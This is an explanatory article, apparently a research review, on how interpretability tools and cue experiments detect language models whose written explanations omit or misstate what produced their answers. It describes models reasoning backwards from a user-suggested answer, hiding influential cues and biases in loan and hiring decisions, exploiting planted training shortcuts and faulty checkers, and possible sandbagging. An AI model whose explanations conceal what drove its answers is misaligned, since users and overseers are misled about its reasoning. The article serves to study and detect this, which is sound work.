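# Finding and suppressing explanatory shortcuts in language models with interpretability tools

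## What explanatory shortcuts are and what the tools can read

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If a user asks how it got an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by continuing the text in the way its training has made likely. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the computation was by examining the numbers inside the network, which gives them something to check the explanation against. For example, a model's explanation of how it added two two-digit numbers can differ greatly from the computation it used.

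### The 36 + 59 case

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with more readable units called features, each of which responds to a recognisable property of the text, and graphed how the features influenced one another.

One path in the graph handles last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup-table feature for adding numbers with those endings, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

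To check that the real model, and not only the stand-in, works this way, the researchers flipped the sign of the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, which matches keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. Flipping the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against relying too heavily on such interpretations of exact numbers.

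In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got 95. The model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the graph for that answer showed the same lookup and size features as before. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns the two skills separately. On their account, it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding are whatever training happened to produce that worked.

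The reply is partly true. The model does have something like a memorised 6 + 9, as many people do. But the traced computation has no carry and uses an estimate of the sum's size instead.

An *explanatory template* is a stock form of explanation that a model gives across many cases, whether or not it describes how the answer came about. A *faithful explanation* reports what caused the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into four conditions. First, the stated steps must matter. If negating a step doesn't change the answer, the step played no part in producing it. Second, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other, unstated cause. Third, the explanation must include every critical cause. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound, though they concede that a model can reason badly, so this condition applies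 more to the reasoning than to the report of it.

They classify the addition case as a problem of completeness, where an account leaves something out, and describe this kind of failure as lossy rather than false. That seems a little lenient, because the explanation includes a specific step, carrying the 1, that nobody found in the computation. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the good graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The model could be carrying the 1 in a part of the computation that the graphs don't cover.

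Here the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. The model reads that text as it continues, so the written steps may affect the answer. An unfaithful explanation given after the answer therefore does not show that a chain of thought would have been unfaithful.

### Shortcuts in the answer

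In machine learning, a *shortcut* in the narrow sense is a route to an answer that relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer but does not make it right. This sense is more helpful here than the broader one Barez and colleagues use when they call the lookup table a shortcut. The table relies on the fact that 6 and 9 sum to a number ending in 5, which is part of what makes 95 right. Haiku's addition is therefore a sound, if unfamiliar, method, but the explanation it gives describes a different one.

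*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects the standard examples of shortcuts. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relied on the grass. A pneumonia detector performed well on X-rays from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

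They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. If test data has the same coincidence as the training data, a network that uses location can score as well as one that uses shape.

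In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. In the training set they examined, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and 261 contradicted it. Four models trained on the set scored well on its test set. On new sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

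One of the four, BERT, scored 0% on sentences that merely swapped subject and object, although earlier work had given good evidence that BERT could tell subjects from objects. BERT apparently had the information but did not use it to answer, so information read out of a network may not be information the network uses.

A shortcut can operate alongside genuine reasoning. When Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues find that it uses both a genuine two-step route through Texas and a more direct association with Austin.

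The same paper describes a case that combines a shortcut in the answer with a misleading account. Haiku had to compute the cosine of 23423, which it cannot do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph indicates that the model found this value by working backwards from the 4, using the coming multiplication by 5. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match.

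The suggested 4 is a *cue*, a detail in the prompt that should not decide the answer. *Cue use* means that the cue changes the answer. Researchers test for this by varying the cue. *Cue acknowledgement* means that the written reasoning mentions the cue.

An *explanatory shortcut* is an explanatory template that a model gives in place of an account of what produced its answer. This working term, which is not an established one, connects research on shortcut learning, which is about answers, with research on unfaithful chains of thought, which is about explanations. The 36 + 59 reply gives an explanatory shortcut for a sound answer, and the cosine example shows that the answer can be unsound as well.

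Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning describes its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and about 21.7% of them based a method or a safety claim on this assumption.

### When a template is dominant

A template is *dominant* if it appears across many cases whose internal causes differ. Showing this would take a set of sums that the model computed by different methods but explained in the same words. A single explanation that mentions carrying the one is not enough. Methods certainly differ, at least between models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and proposes that they add by manipulating it. If those models also gave the school method as their explanation, models would be giving the same explanation for two quite different mechanisms.

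A related idea comes from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, who trained models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) and noticed reasoning that looked varied but had stopped responding to the task. They call this template collapse. With X for the input and Z for the reasoning text, the total variety in the reasoning splits in two:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The middle term, mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it came from. The last term measures how much the reasoning varies when the same input is repeated. In template collapse, the last term stays high while the middle term falls towards zero. One of their tests is to match a piece of reasoning to its source in a batch of inputs. With 64 inputs, the match for fully collapsed reasoning would be correct about 1.56% of the time, which is chance.

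This measure would miss the explanation that the model carried the one. A reply containing 6, 9, 15 and 95 is easy to match to 36 + 59, but a template with blanks for the numbers can produce that match even if it has nothing to do with what caused the answer. Establishing dominance in the sense used here therefore requires evidence about causes, which text alone can't provide.

Such evidence is scarce for freer kinds of writing. The closest study is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), in which four multimodal models judged whether 1,400 photographs were real or AI-generated and gave a short reason each time. To code the 5,599 reasons, the researchers needed a category called "no-anomaly default template" for cases where a model stated that no signs of AI were visible and pointed to nothing in the image.

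The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. A reason of this form reads the same whether the image is a real photograph or a missed fake. The researchers queried the models through an online service that returned only text, so they could not link the template to causes inside the models.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) identifies factors that shift hiring, loan and admissions decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. For example, Black-sounding names shifted hiring decisions in five models. This is evidence that the reasoning omits these factors, but it again reveals little about the mechanism. Researchers have paired explanations with some understanding of their internal causes in arithmetic, classification and multiple-choice tasks, but extending those results to free-form reasoning is a guess.

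If a model's explanations don't match what it does because training never connects the two, training could perhaps connect them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of descriptions of internal computations, using the results of interpretability tools as ground truth. The models generalised to new questions to some degree, and a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The explanations are only as good as the tools that supplied the ground truth.

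### What there is to read

Nearly all of these tools work on the *residual stream*, the vector (a list of numbers) that a transformer keeps at each token position. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are stacks of layers, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position. In the addition example, attention brings information about 36 and 59 to the position of the equals sign, where later layers combine it.

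An attention head determines which positions to read from and what information to move from them. Ameisen and colleagues hold the choice of positions fixed when they build their graphs, so the graphs show what information moved but cannot explain why. In the cosine case, they show the suggested 4 feeding into the answer, but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most serve several unrelated purposes, so researchers look instead for *directions*, combinations of the numbers in an activation vector that correspond to a property. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Attribution* scores how much an input token or internal component contributed to an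 output. *Ablation* removes a component, direction or feature from the computation to see what changes, and *steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

### Reading, removing and adding a direction

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic behind probes, ablation and steering, though a real residual stream has thousands. Suppose the average vector is (5, 4) over prompts that contain a cue and (2, 0) over prompts that do not. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds its directions in the same way, from prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts. Suppose also that a new prompt has the vector h = (4, 2).

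*Reading* means taking the dot product w·h, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With w = v, the new prompt gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The two averages give 6.2 and 1.2. With a threshold halfway between them, at 3.7, the new prompt counts as containing the cue. A trained probe learns w and the threshold from labelled examples, and its w may differ from v.

*Removing* subtracts the projection of h on v, that is, the part of h that lies along v:

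h − (v·h)v = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The reading along v is now zero. *Adding* gives h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the result is (5.2, 3.6) and the reading rises to 6. A negative α lowers the reading, and α = −8 takes it from 4 to −4. This reversal is a stronger intervention than removal and corresponds to what Ameisen and colleagues did to the features for the final 6.

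Suppose also that the model keeps some second, useful property along u = (1, 0).

| Operation | Resulting vector | Reading along v | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Remove v | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Add 2v | (5.2, 3.6) | 6 | 5.2 |
| Add −8v | (−0.8, −4.4) | −4 | −0.8 |

Every intervention on v also changed the reading along u. Any resulting change in behaviour beyond the intended one is a *side effect*. The interventions leave readings unchanged only along directions at right angles to v, such as (0.8, −0.6), and the properties a model needs may not lie at right angles to the property a researcher wants to remove.

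This makes it harder to infer a cause from an intervention. If removing v changes the answer, the cue may have been driving the answer, or the damage along u may have been enough to change it. If adding v changes the answer, the direction can influence the model, but we still don't know whether it was doing so before the intervention. *There Is More to Refusal* therefore treats its own additions and removals as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and does not claim that the direction mediates refusal.

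## Telling a shortcut from a faithful explanation

A model can take a shortcut and explain it faithfully, so whether it took the shortcut and whether it acknowledged doing so are separate questions. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model would otherwise have chosen D, but it answers B and writes "I followed the professor's suggestion". This explanation is accurate even though the answer relies on a shortcut.

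### Use and acknowledgement

A researcher could ask a model 100 questions without a cue, then ask them again, adding that a professor suggested an answer the model did not choose the first time. An invented breakdown of the 100 replies follows.

| | Reasoning mentions the professor | Reasoning does not mention the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Model switches to the suggested answer | 8 replies, such as "The professor says B, so I choose B" | 32 replies, such as an argument for B from the facts of the question |
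| Model keeps its own answer | 15 replies, such as "The professor says B, but my working gives D" | 45 replies, such as an argument for D |

The model used the cue in 40 replies and acknowledged it in 8 of them, or 20%. Suppose an intervention makes the model ignore most suggestions, so that it uses only 10 and acknowledges 2 of them. The acknowledgment rate is still 20%, but unacknowledged use has fallen from 32 cases to 8. A different intervention could leave all 40 uses in place and get the model to acknowledge 32 of them, which also leaves 8 unacknowledged. A researcher who reports only the fall from 32 to 8 hasn't told us whether the model followed the professor less often or admitted it more often.

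An explanation that mentions a cue can also be inaccurate. If the professor had suggested D, the model might have written that it followed the professor even though it would have answered D anyway.

The table also simplifies what "would have answered" means, because models usually sample their replies and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without the cue and 60% of the time with it. If the cue never pushes the model away from B, then a third of the B answers given with the cue would have been B without it, but we can't tell from a single reply whether it is one of them. Most cue experiments can therefore measure how often a model uses a cue more reliably than they can determine whether it used the cue in any one reply.

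### Adding a cue

The usual experiment adds a cue, keeps the replies in which the answer switches to match it, and counts how many of them acknowledge the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Barez and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a suggested answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are early-2025 reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, so these rates are not estimates for the strongest current models.

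Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the experiment on three small open-weight models. The cues were a Stanford professor's suggestion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning left out the cue at least 80% of the time, and almost always when the cue was the metadata or the squares.

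They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue, and it was inaccurate. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the replies it marked as acknowledging the cue actually did, and it found only 31% of the replies that did. Agreement can be high despite these errors because acknowledgements are rare, so a judge that nearly always answers "no" will usually be right. The finding that omission is common probably still holds, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

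A planted suggestion is also an odd thing to find in a prompt. The hiring, loan and admissions factors in *Biases in the Blind Spot* are more natural. For each factor c, the researchers had a language model write two versions of an application, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Let D⁺ be the applications that the model under test accepts only in the promoting version, and D⁻ those it accepts only in the other version. The factor is an *unverbalised bias* if:

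1. |D⁺| and |D⁻| differ by a statistically significant amount, and
2. the reasoning cites c as a justification in at most 30% of the cases in D⁺ and D⁻ together.

Comparing D⁺ with D⁻ is better than counting changed decisions, because a model that samples its replies changes some decisions at random, about equally often in each direction. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals in 2,500. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the replies where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version, but judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other.

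The same factor can belong in different cells of the table for different models. In the hiring task, an applicant's Spanish was an unverbalised bias in only one of the seven models, QwQ-32B. The other six cited it as a reason too often for it to count as unverbalised. However, the definition treats a reply that dismisses religion as "not a factor" as verbalising it, so a model that falsely denied using a factor would escape detection.

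### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompt. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published example it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it ignored the hemispheres and argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but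 together they suggest that something other than the stated geography decided the answer.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5 percentage points towards yes or no. The lean also had to favour the wrong answer on the question with the lower accuracy. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning, had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

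These rates aren't comparable with the much higher omission rates in cue experiments, which count only replies where the cue changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by every pair in the set, including those where the model had no difficulty. More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with 64,000 tokens, partly because it invented grounds for answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

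The cause of these contradictions is uncertain. The model may have a bias towards answering no to that kind of question and then produce an argument for that answer. Or the changed wording may lead it to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning could accurately reflect inconsistent recall. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because probes found some trace of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. They also warn that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful to the internal computation.

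### Removing the cue

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define shortcuts by what happens when the cue disappears. Let q be a question, h a cue and V a checker that marks answers right or wrong. The model M receives the cue with the question and produces reasoning r and an answer a:

M(h ⊕ q) = (r, a)

The reasoning r is a *shortcut sample* if the answer a passes the check V but the model's answer to the question q alone fails it. The researchers apply this definition to an authoritative suggestion in the prompt and a hidden pattern that a model learns to exploit in training. For the hidden pattern, they used reinforcement learning to train models on maths questions where each question's index number was its answer.

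They also trained models with a faulty checker that accepted any number divisible by 5. The prompt had no cue to remove in this case, so they kept the model's answer and replaced the faulty checker with a proper one. They counted a sample as a shortcut if it passed the faulty checker but failed the proper one.

Their detector looks for *premature answer commitment*, which means high confidence in an answer early in the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning after each step, inserts the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, and reads the model's probabilities p for the next token. The score is the negative entropy of those probabilities:

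C = Σ p log p

If four tokens are equally likely, C is about −1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, C is about −0.17. C should rise over the reply if the model works towards its answer, but it may be high from the start if the model copied a cue. The area under the curve of C over the reply summarises this in one number. The method requires the token probabilities but not the right answer.

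The experiments used three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen shortcut sample higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On maths, AUROC was 0.78 to 0.83 for authoritative suggestions, 0.86 to 0.94 for the hidden pattern and 0.90 to 0.95 for the faulty checker. Detection was harder on questions about computer code, at 0.64 to 0.77.

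The faulty-checker result is less impressive than it looks, because a detector could do well by picking up signs of error. Every shortcut sample has a wrong answer and every faithful sample has a right one. Authoritative suggestions avoid this problem because shortcut and faithful samples both reach the right answer. On maths, detection scores are lowest for these suggestions.

Asking the models for their confidence was a poor way to tell shortcuts from faithful explanations. They often reported lower confidence on shortcut samples than on faithful ones, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But the low confidence may be accurate, because a shortcut sample is by definition a question that the model fails without help.

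### Where removal fails

The definition leaves out every case in which the model copied the cue but could have answered the question without it. Suppose the right answer to an easy question is B, and compare three ways of answering it.

| How the model answers | No cue | Cue suggests B | Cue suggests C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer and ignores cues | B | B | B |
| Copies any cue, and works out the answer only if there is none | B | B | C |
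| Works out the answer, and copies a cue only if it gets stuck | B | B | B |

Removing a correct cue changes nothing in any row. The model in the middle row took a shortcut, but its reply does not meet the definition and could even end up among the faithful samples. Changing the cue to C exposes the copying. To tell the other two models apart, a researcher would also need a question that they cannot solve. Removing the cue should become less likely to reveal a shortcut as models improve, because they can solve more questions without it.

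Early commitment to an answer does not prove that a model took a shortcut, because a model can also commit early when it knows the answer. *Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model produces after its answer is settled. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for it by cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence and checking whether the answer changes, but warns that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful. For example, if a model knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 and then writes that it recalled the times table, its explanation is post-hoc but true.

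*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already held a strong belief about the answer. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the belief was weak. An unchanged answer may therefore be a sign of knowledge.

### Whether a written step matters

Cue experiments test whether the reasoning left out a cause. Another kind of test checks whether what the reasoning does include had any effect. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of human-labeled chains of thought, distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from a *spurious reasoning chain*, whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

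The simplest measure deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this measure with the human labels and found that faithful reasoning tended to score lower than unfaithful reasoning, although it would be expected to score higher because the answer depends on it. The measure's AUROC was 0.349, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among replies with right answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for post-hoc reasoning.

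They suggest that a model can work out a deleted step again if it really solved the problem, but not if it built an argument around a given answer. If so, deleting a step has the same flaw as removing a cue, because the model can still reach its answer another way.

They also found that 69% of the reasoning labelled unfaithful came with wrong answers. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every automatic measure they tried. A language model prompted to act as judge did better overall, at 0.782, but it scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. A detector of unfaithful reasoning therefore needs testing on right and wrong answers separately. Human labels are also limited, because they record people's judgements of the reasoning and don't measure the model's computation.

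#### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, try to solve the problem of alternative routes by testing each step in two contexts. They keep the earlier steps C intact, slightly change the numbers in step s to get s′, and ask for an answer immediately. This measures whether the step was necessary. Then they change the numbers in the earlier steps as well, giving C′, and repeat the comparison to measure whether the step is sufficient without good support. With y* for the model's final answer, the *True Thinking Score* (TTS) is:

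TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

A step that checks an earlier result can look useless when the earlier steps are intact, because changing it might lower the probability of the final answer only from 0.90 to 0.88. When the earlier steps are corrupted, the same change might lower it from 0.80 to 0.10. The score averages the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.70) = 0.36, so it detects a contribution that a necessity test alone would miss.

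On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's steps scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect *decorative*. Some self-checks, which open with phrases such as "Wait, let me re-evaluate", also appeared decorative. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checks scored below 0.005.

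The 2.3% figure suggests that the reasoning matters less than the measurements show. A step that is necessary but not sufficient, or sufficient but not necessary, cannot score above 0.5, because half of its score is zero. Only a step that does well on both tests can pass 0.7. The method also has the model answer directly after the step being tested. An early step may be essential to a later calculation and still score near zero, because the model can't give the final answer at that point whether the step is right or wrong. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and likely to miss some causal paths.

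They did find some internal support for the score. They computed a steering direction, the difference between average activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it at steps whose numbers they had altered. When the Qwen model had ignored the altered AIME step, adding the direction flipped its correct answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the direction to make models ignore a step had a less specific effect. In Nemotron, another model, subtraction changed the answer in 91.2% of AIME cases, but a random vector did so in 76.5%, so almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to make that model drop the altered step.

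#### Unlearning a step

All of these tests edit the text, but the model can use what it learned in training to restore what the researcher changed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues change the model instead (*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, 2025). They fine-tune it to make the content words of one reasoning step less likely, while keeping its predictions on steps from other questions close to the original. Then they ask the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model was relying on the information in that step. They count an explanation as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

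The test covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. The share of explanations that passed ranged from 22.2% for Phi-3 on one dataset to 85.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another. The models kept almost all of their general ability, and on average at least 94.8% of their answers to a sample of other questions stayed the same.

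Even so, some answers will change by accident. If unlearning a step changes 3% of unrelated answers, about 14% of five-step explanations would pass by accident alone, assuming the accidents are independent. That is too few to explain the high pass rates, but it matters when interpreting the low ones.

Tutek and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can also fail the unlearning test, either because the unlearning did not work or because the model had several valid ways to reach the answer and lost only one. They therefore treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. People were poor judges of which steps mattered. Human ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning it.

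### Whether omitting a cue is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues consider an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out a critical cause. One of their examples is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 as the perimeter without mentioning where it came from. They would accept a simplified account that omitted some internal computations, as long as it got the important causes and their relations right.

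Zaman and Srivastava reply that researchers who use cue experiments mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, so any account in words has to leave some of it out. They think reasoning that omits the professor may still accurately describe other influences on the answer.

As evidence, they ran other tests on replies that had failed the cue test. Replacing the entire chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these replies in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half of the replies they could test with one of the Llama models. Both results held when they restricted the analysis to reasoning without any words from the cue, so the weak judge doesn't account for them. The results show that much of this reasoning affected the answer, but not that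 it reported the cue.

The same paper argues that models often omit a cue for lack of room, and would mention it given more attempts. Its measure, *faithful@k*, is the chance that at least one of k replies acknowledges the cue. If c of n sampled replies do so, then:

faithful@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

If one reply in 8 contains an acknowledgement, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@4 is 0.5. One model's score for the professor's suggestion rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the small models' curves for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat.

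Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as evidence that the model reasons about the professor every time but only sometimes says so. This argument is weak because the measure rises with k even if the model acknowledges the cue at random. A model that mentioned the professor in a random 13% of replies would reach about 0.89 at k = 16, while one that mentioned the metadata in 0.2% would reach about 0.03. Different rates of chance acknowledgement would therefore produce much the same contrast, and a user normally reads only one reply anyway.

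Their best evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that goes around it. Let x be the question alone and x_h the question with the cue. The model's reasoning is c without the cue and c_h with it, and p is the probability of the suggested answer. They measure a natural direct effect (NDE) and a natural indirect effect (NIE):

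NDE = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

NIE = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the cue nor the reasoning it prompted. If adding the cue but keeping the reasoning written without it raises p to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If p is 0.55 with the reasoning the cue prompted but without the cue itself, the indirect effect is 0.45. The written reasoning then carries much of the cue's influence, even if the professor never appears in it.

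The professor's suggestion had an indirect effect reliably above zero in all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata and smaller for black squares. Results were more mixed in larger models. In Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, so the reasoning worked against the suggested answer.

These results are evidence that the chain of thought affects the answer, but they don't settle whether it is faithful, because reasoning can carry the influence of a cue without mentioning it. Under the conditions set out by Barez and colleagues, such reasoning can matter to the answer and still be incomplete. When the cue alone decides between B and D, the omission is also hard to excuse as mere compression, because anyone who reads the explanation to learn why the model chose B will be misled. Zaman and Srivastava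 have a stronger argument when they say that a missing cue does not make the rest of the reasoning false.

### Nudged reasoning

An omitted cue may nudge many small choices during the reasoning, such as which fact to recall, how much weight to give it and whether to go back and check, rather than fix the answer before the reasoning begins. If the odds of ending at B start at 1 to 9, or 10%, and a cue multiplies them by 1.3 at each of eight such choices, the odds rise about eightfold and the probability of B reaches about 48%. No single sentence would need to look strange. The loan applications fit this pattern, since the financial facts stayed the same and the model weighed them differently.

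On this view, a model may omit a cue without intending to conceal it, because mentioning the cue wouldn't help with the task. For example, restating a professor's opinion doesn't supply a missing calculation.

An experiment should be able to distinguish nudging from early commitment. A researcher could copy longer and longer stretches of the cued reasoning into a prompt without the cue. If the cue works by nudging, the suggested answer should gradually become more likely. If the model commits at the outset, its confidence should be high after the first step. Zhang and colleagues found early confidence in small models with planted shortcuts, while the indirect effects in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments are consistent with nudging. Both could happen, perhaps depending on the cue. Metadata that contains the answer leaves the model little to reason about, but a pattern of black squares can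 more easily act as one influence among several.

### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

A mechanism is *identifiable* from a set of tests if no other mechanism would give the same results. Removing a correct cue does not distinguish the three ways of answering the easy question, because all three give B with or without it. Testing with a wrong cue and a harder question would distinguish them. The causes of the contradictory geography answers have not been separated as clearly, because a tendency to answer "no" and inconsistent recall can produce the same text.

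Examining a model's internals allows more tests but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Suppose two internal routes can each produce the answer on their own. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, just as if the model used neither. Researchers have to remove both to see that they mattered. Ten candidate components have 1,024 possible combinations, and researchers usually test a small fraction of them. This is a practical concern because Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes at once to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

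Parallel routes also make it harder to say what a faithful explanation would be. Zaman and Srivastava describe a model that uses several lines of reasoning, only one of which involves the cue, and writes down one of the others. Its explanation would be true but incomplete. They contrast this with a model whose only line of reasoning depends on the cue, but whose explanation omits the cue. They concede that faithful@k cannot distinguish the two cases, and say that doing so would require a controlled setting where the researcher knows which lines of reasoning are active. Planting a shortcut comes close to that, since the researcher knows what training rewarded, but the model may also have learned to solve some of the questions without the shortcut.

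## Finding shortcuts with linear probes

Researchers can train a linear probe on many comparisons like those in cue experiments, then use it to check a single reply for signs of the shortcut. A good score means the model's activations contain information correlated with the shortcut. Further tests are needed to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Building a probe

To train a probe for the professor's suggestion, a researcher asks a model many questions, each with and without the suggestion. Each reply to a cued question gets the label y = 1 if the suggestion changed the answer and y = 0 if it did not. If the labels recorded only whether the prompt mentioned a professor, the probe would learn to detect that mention, even when the model ignored the suggestion. The researcher also records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of the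 prompt, which gives a vector h for each reply.

*Logistic regression*, the usual method, turns the vector into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for replies with the label 1 and low for the others. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.7, the vector (4, 2) from the earlier two-dimensional example gives w·h + b = 0.3 and p ≈ 0.57, which means the probe puts the probability of a shortcut slightly above one half. A simpler method skips this training and uses the difference between the two averages, as in the earlier example.

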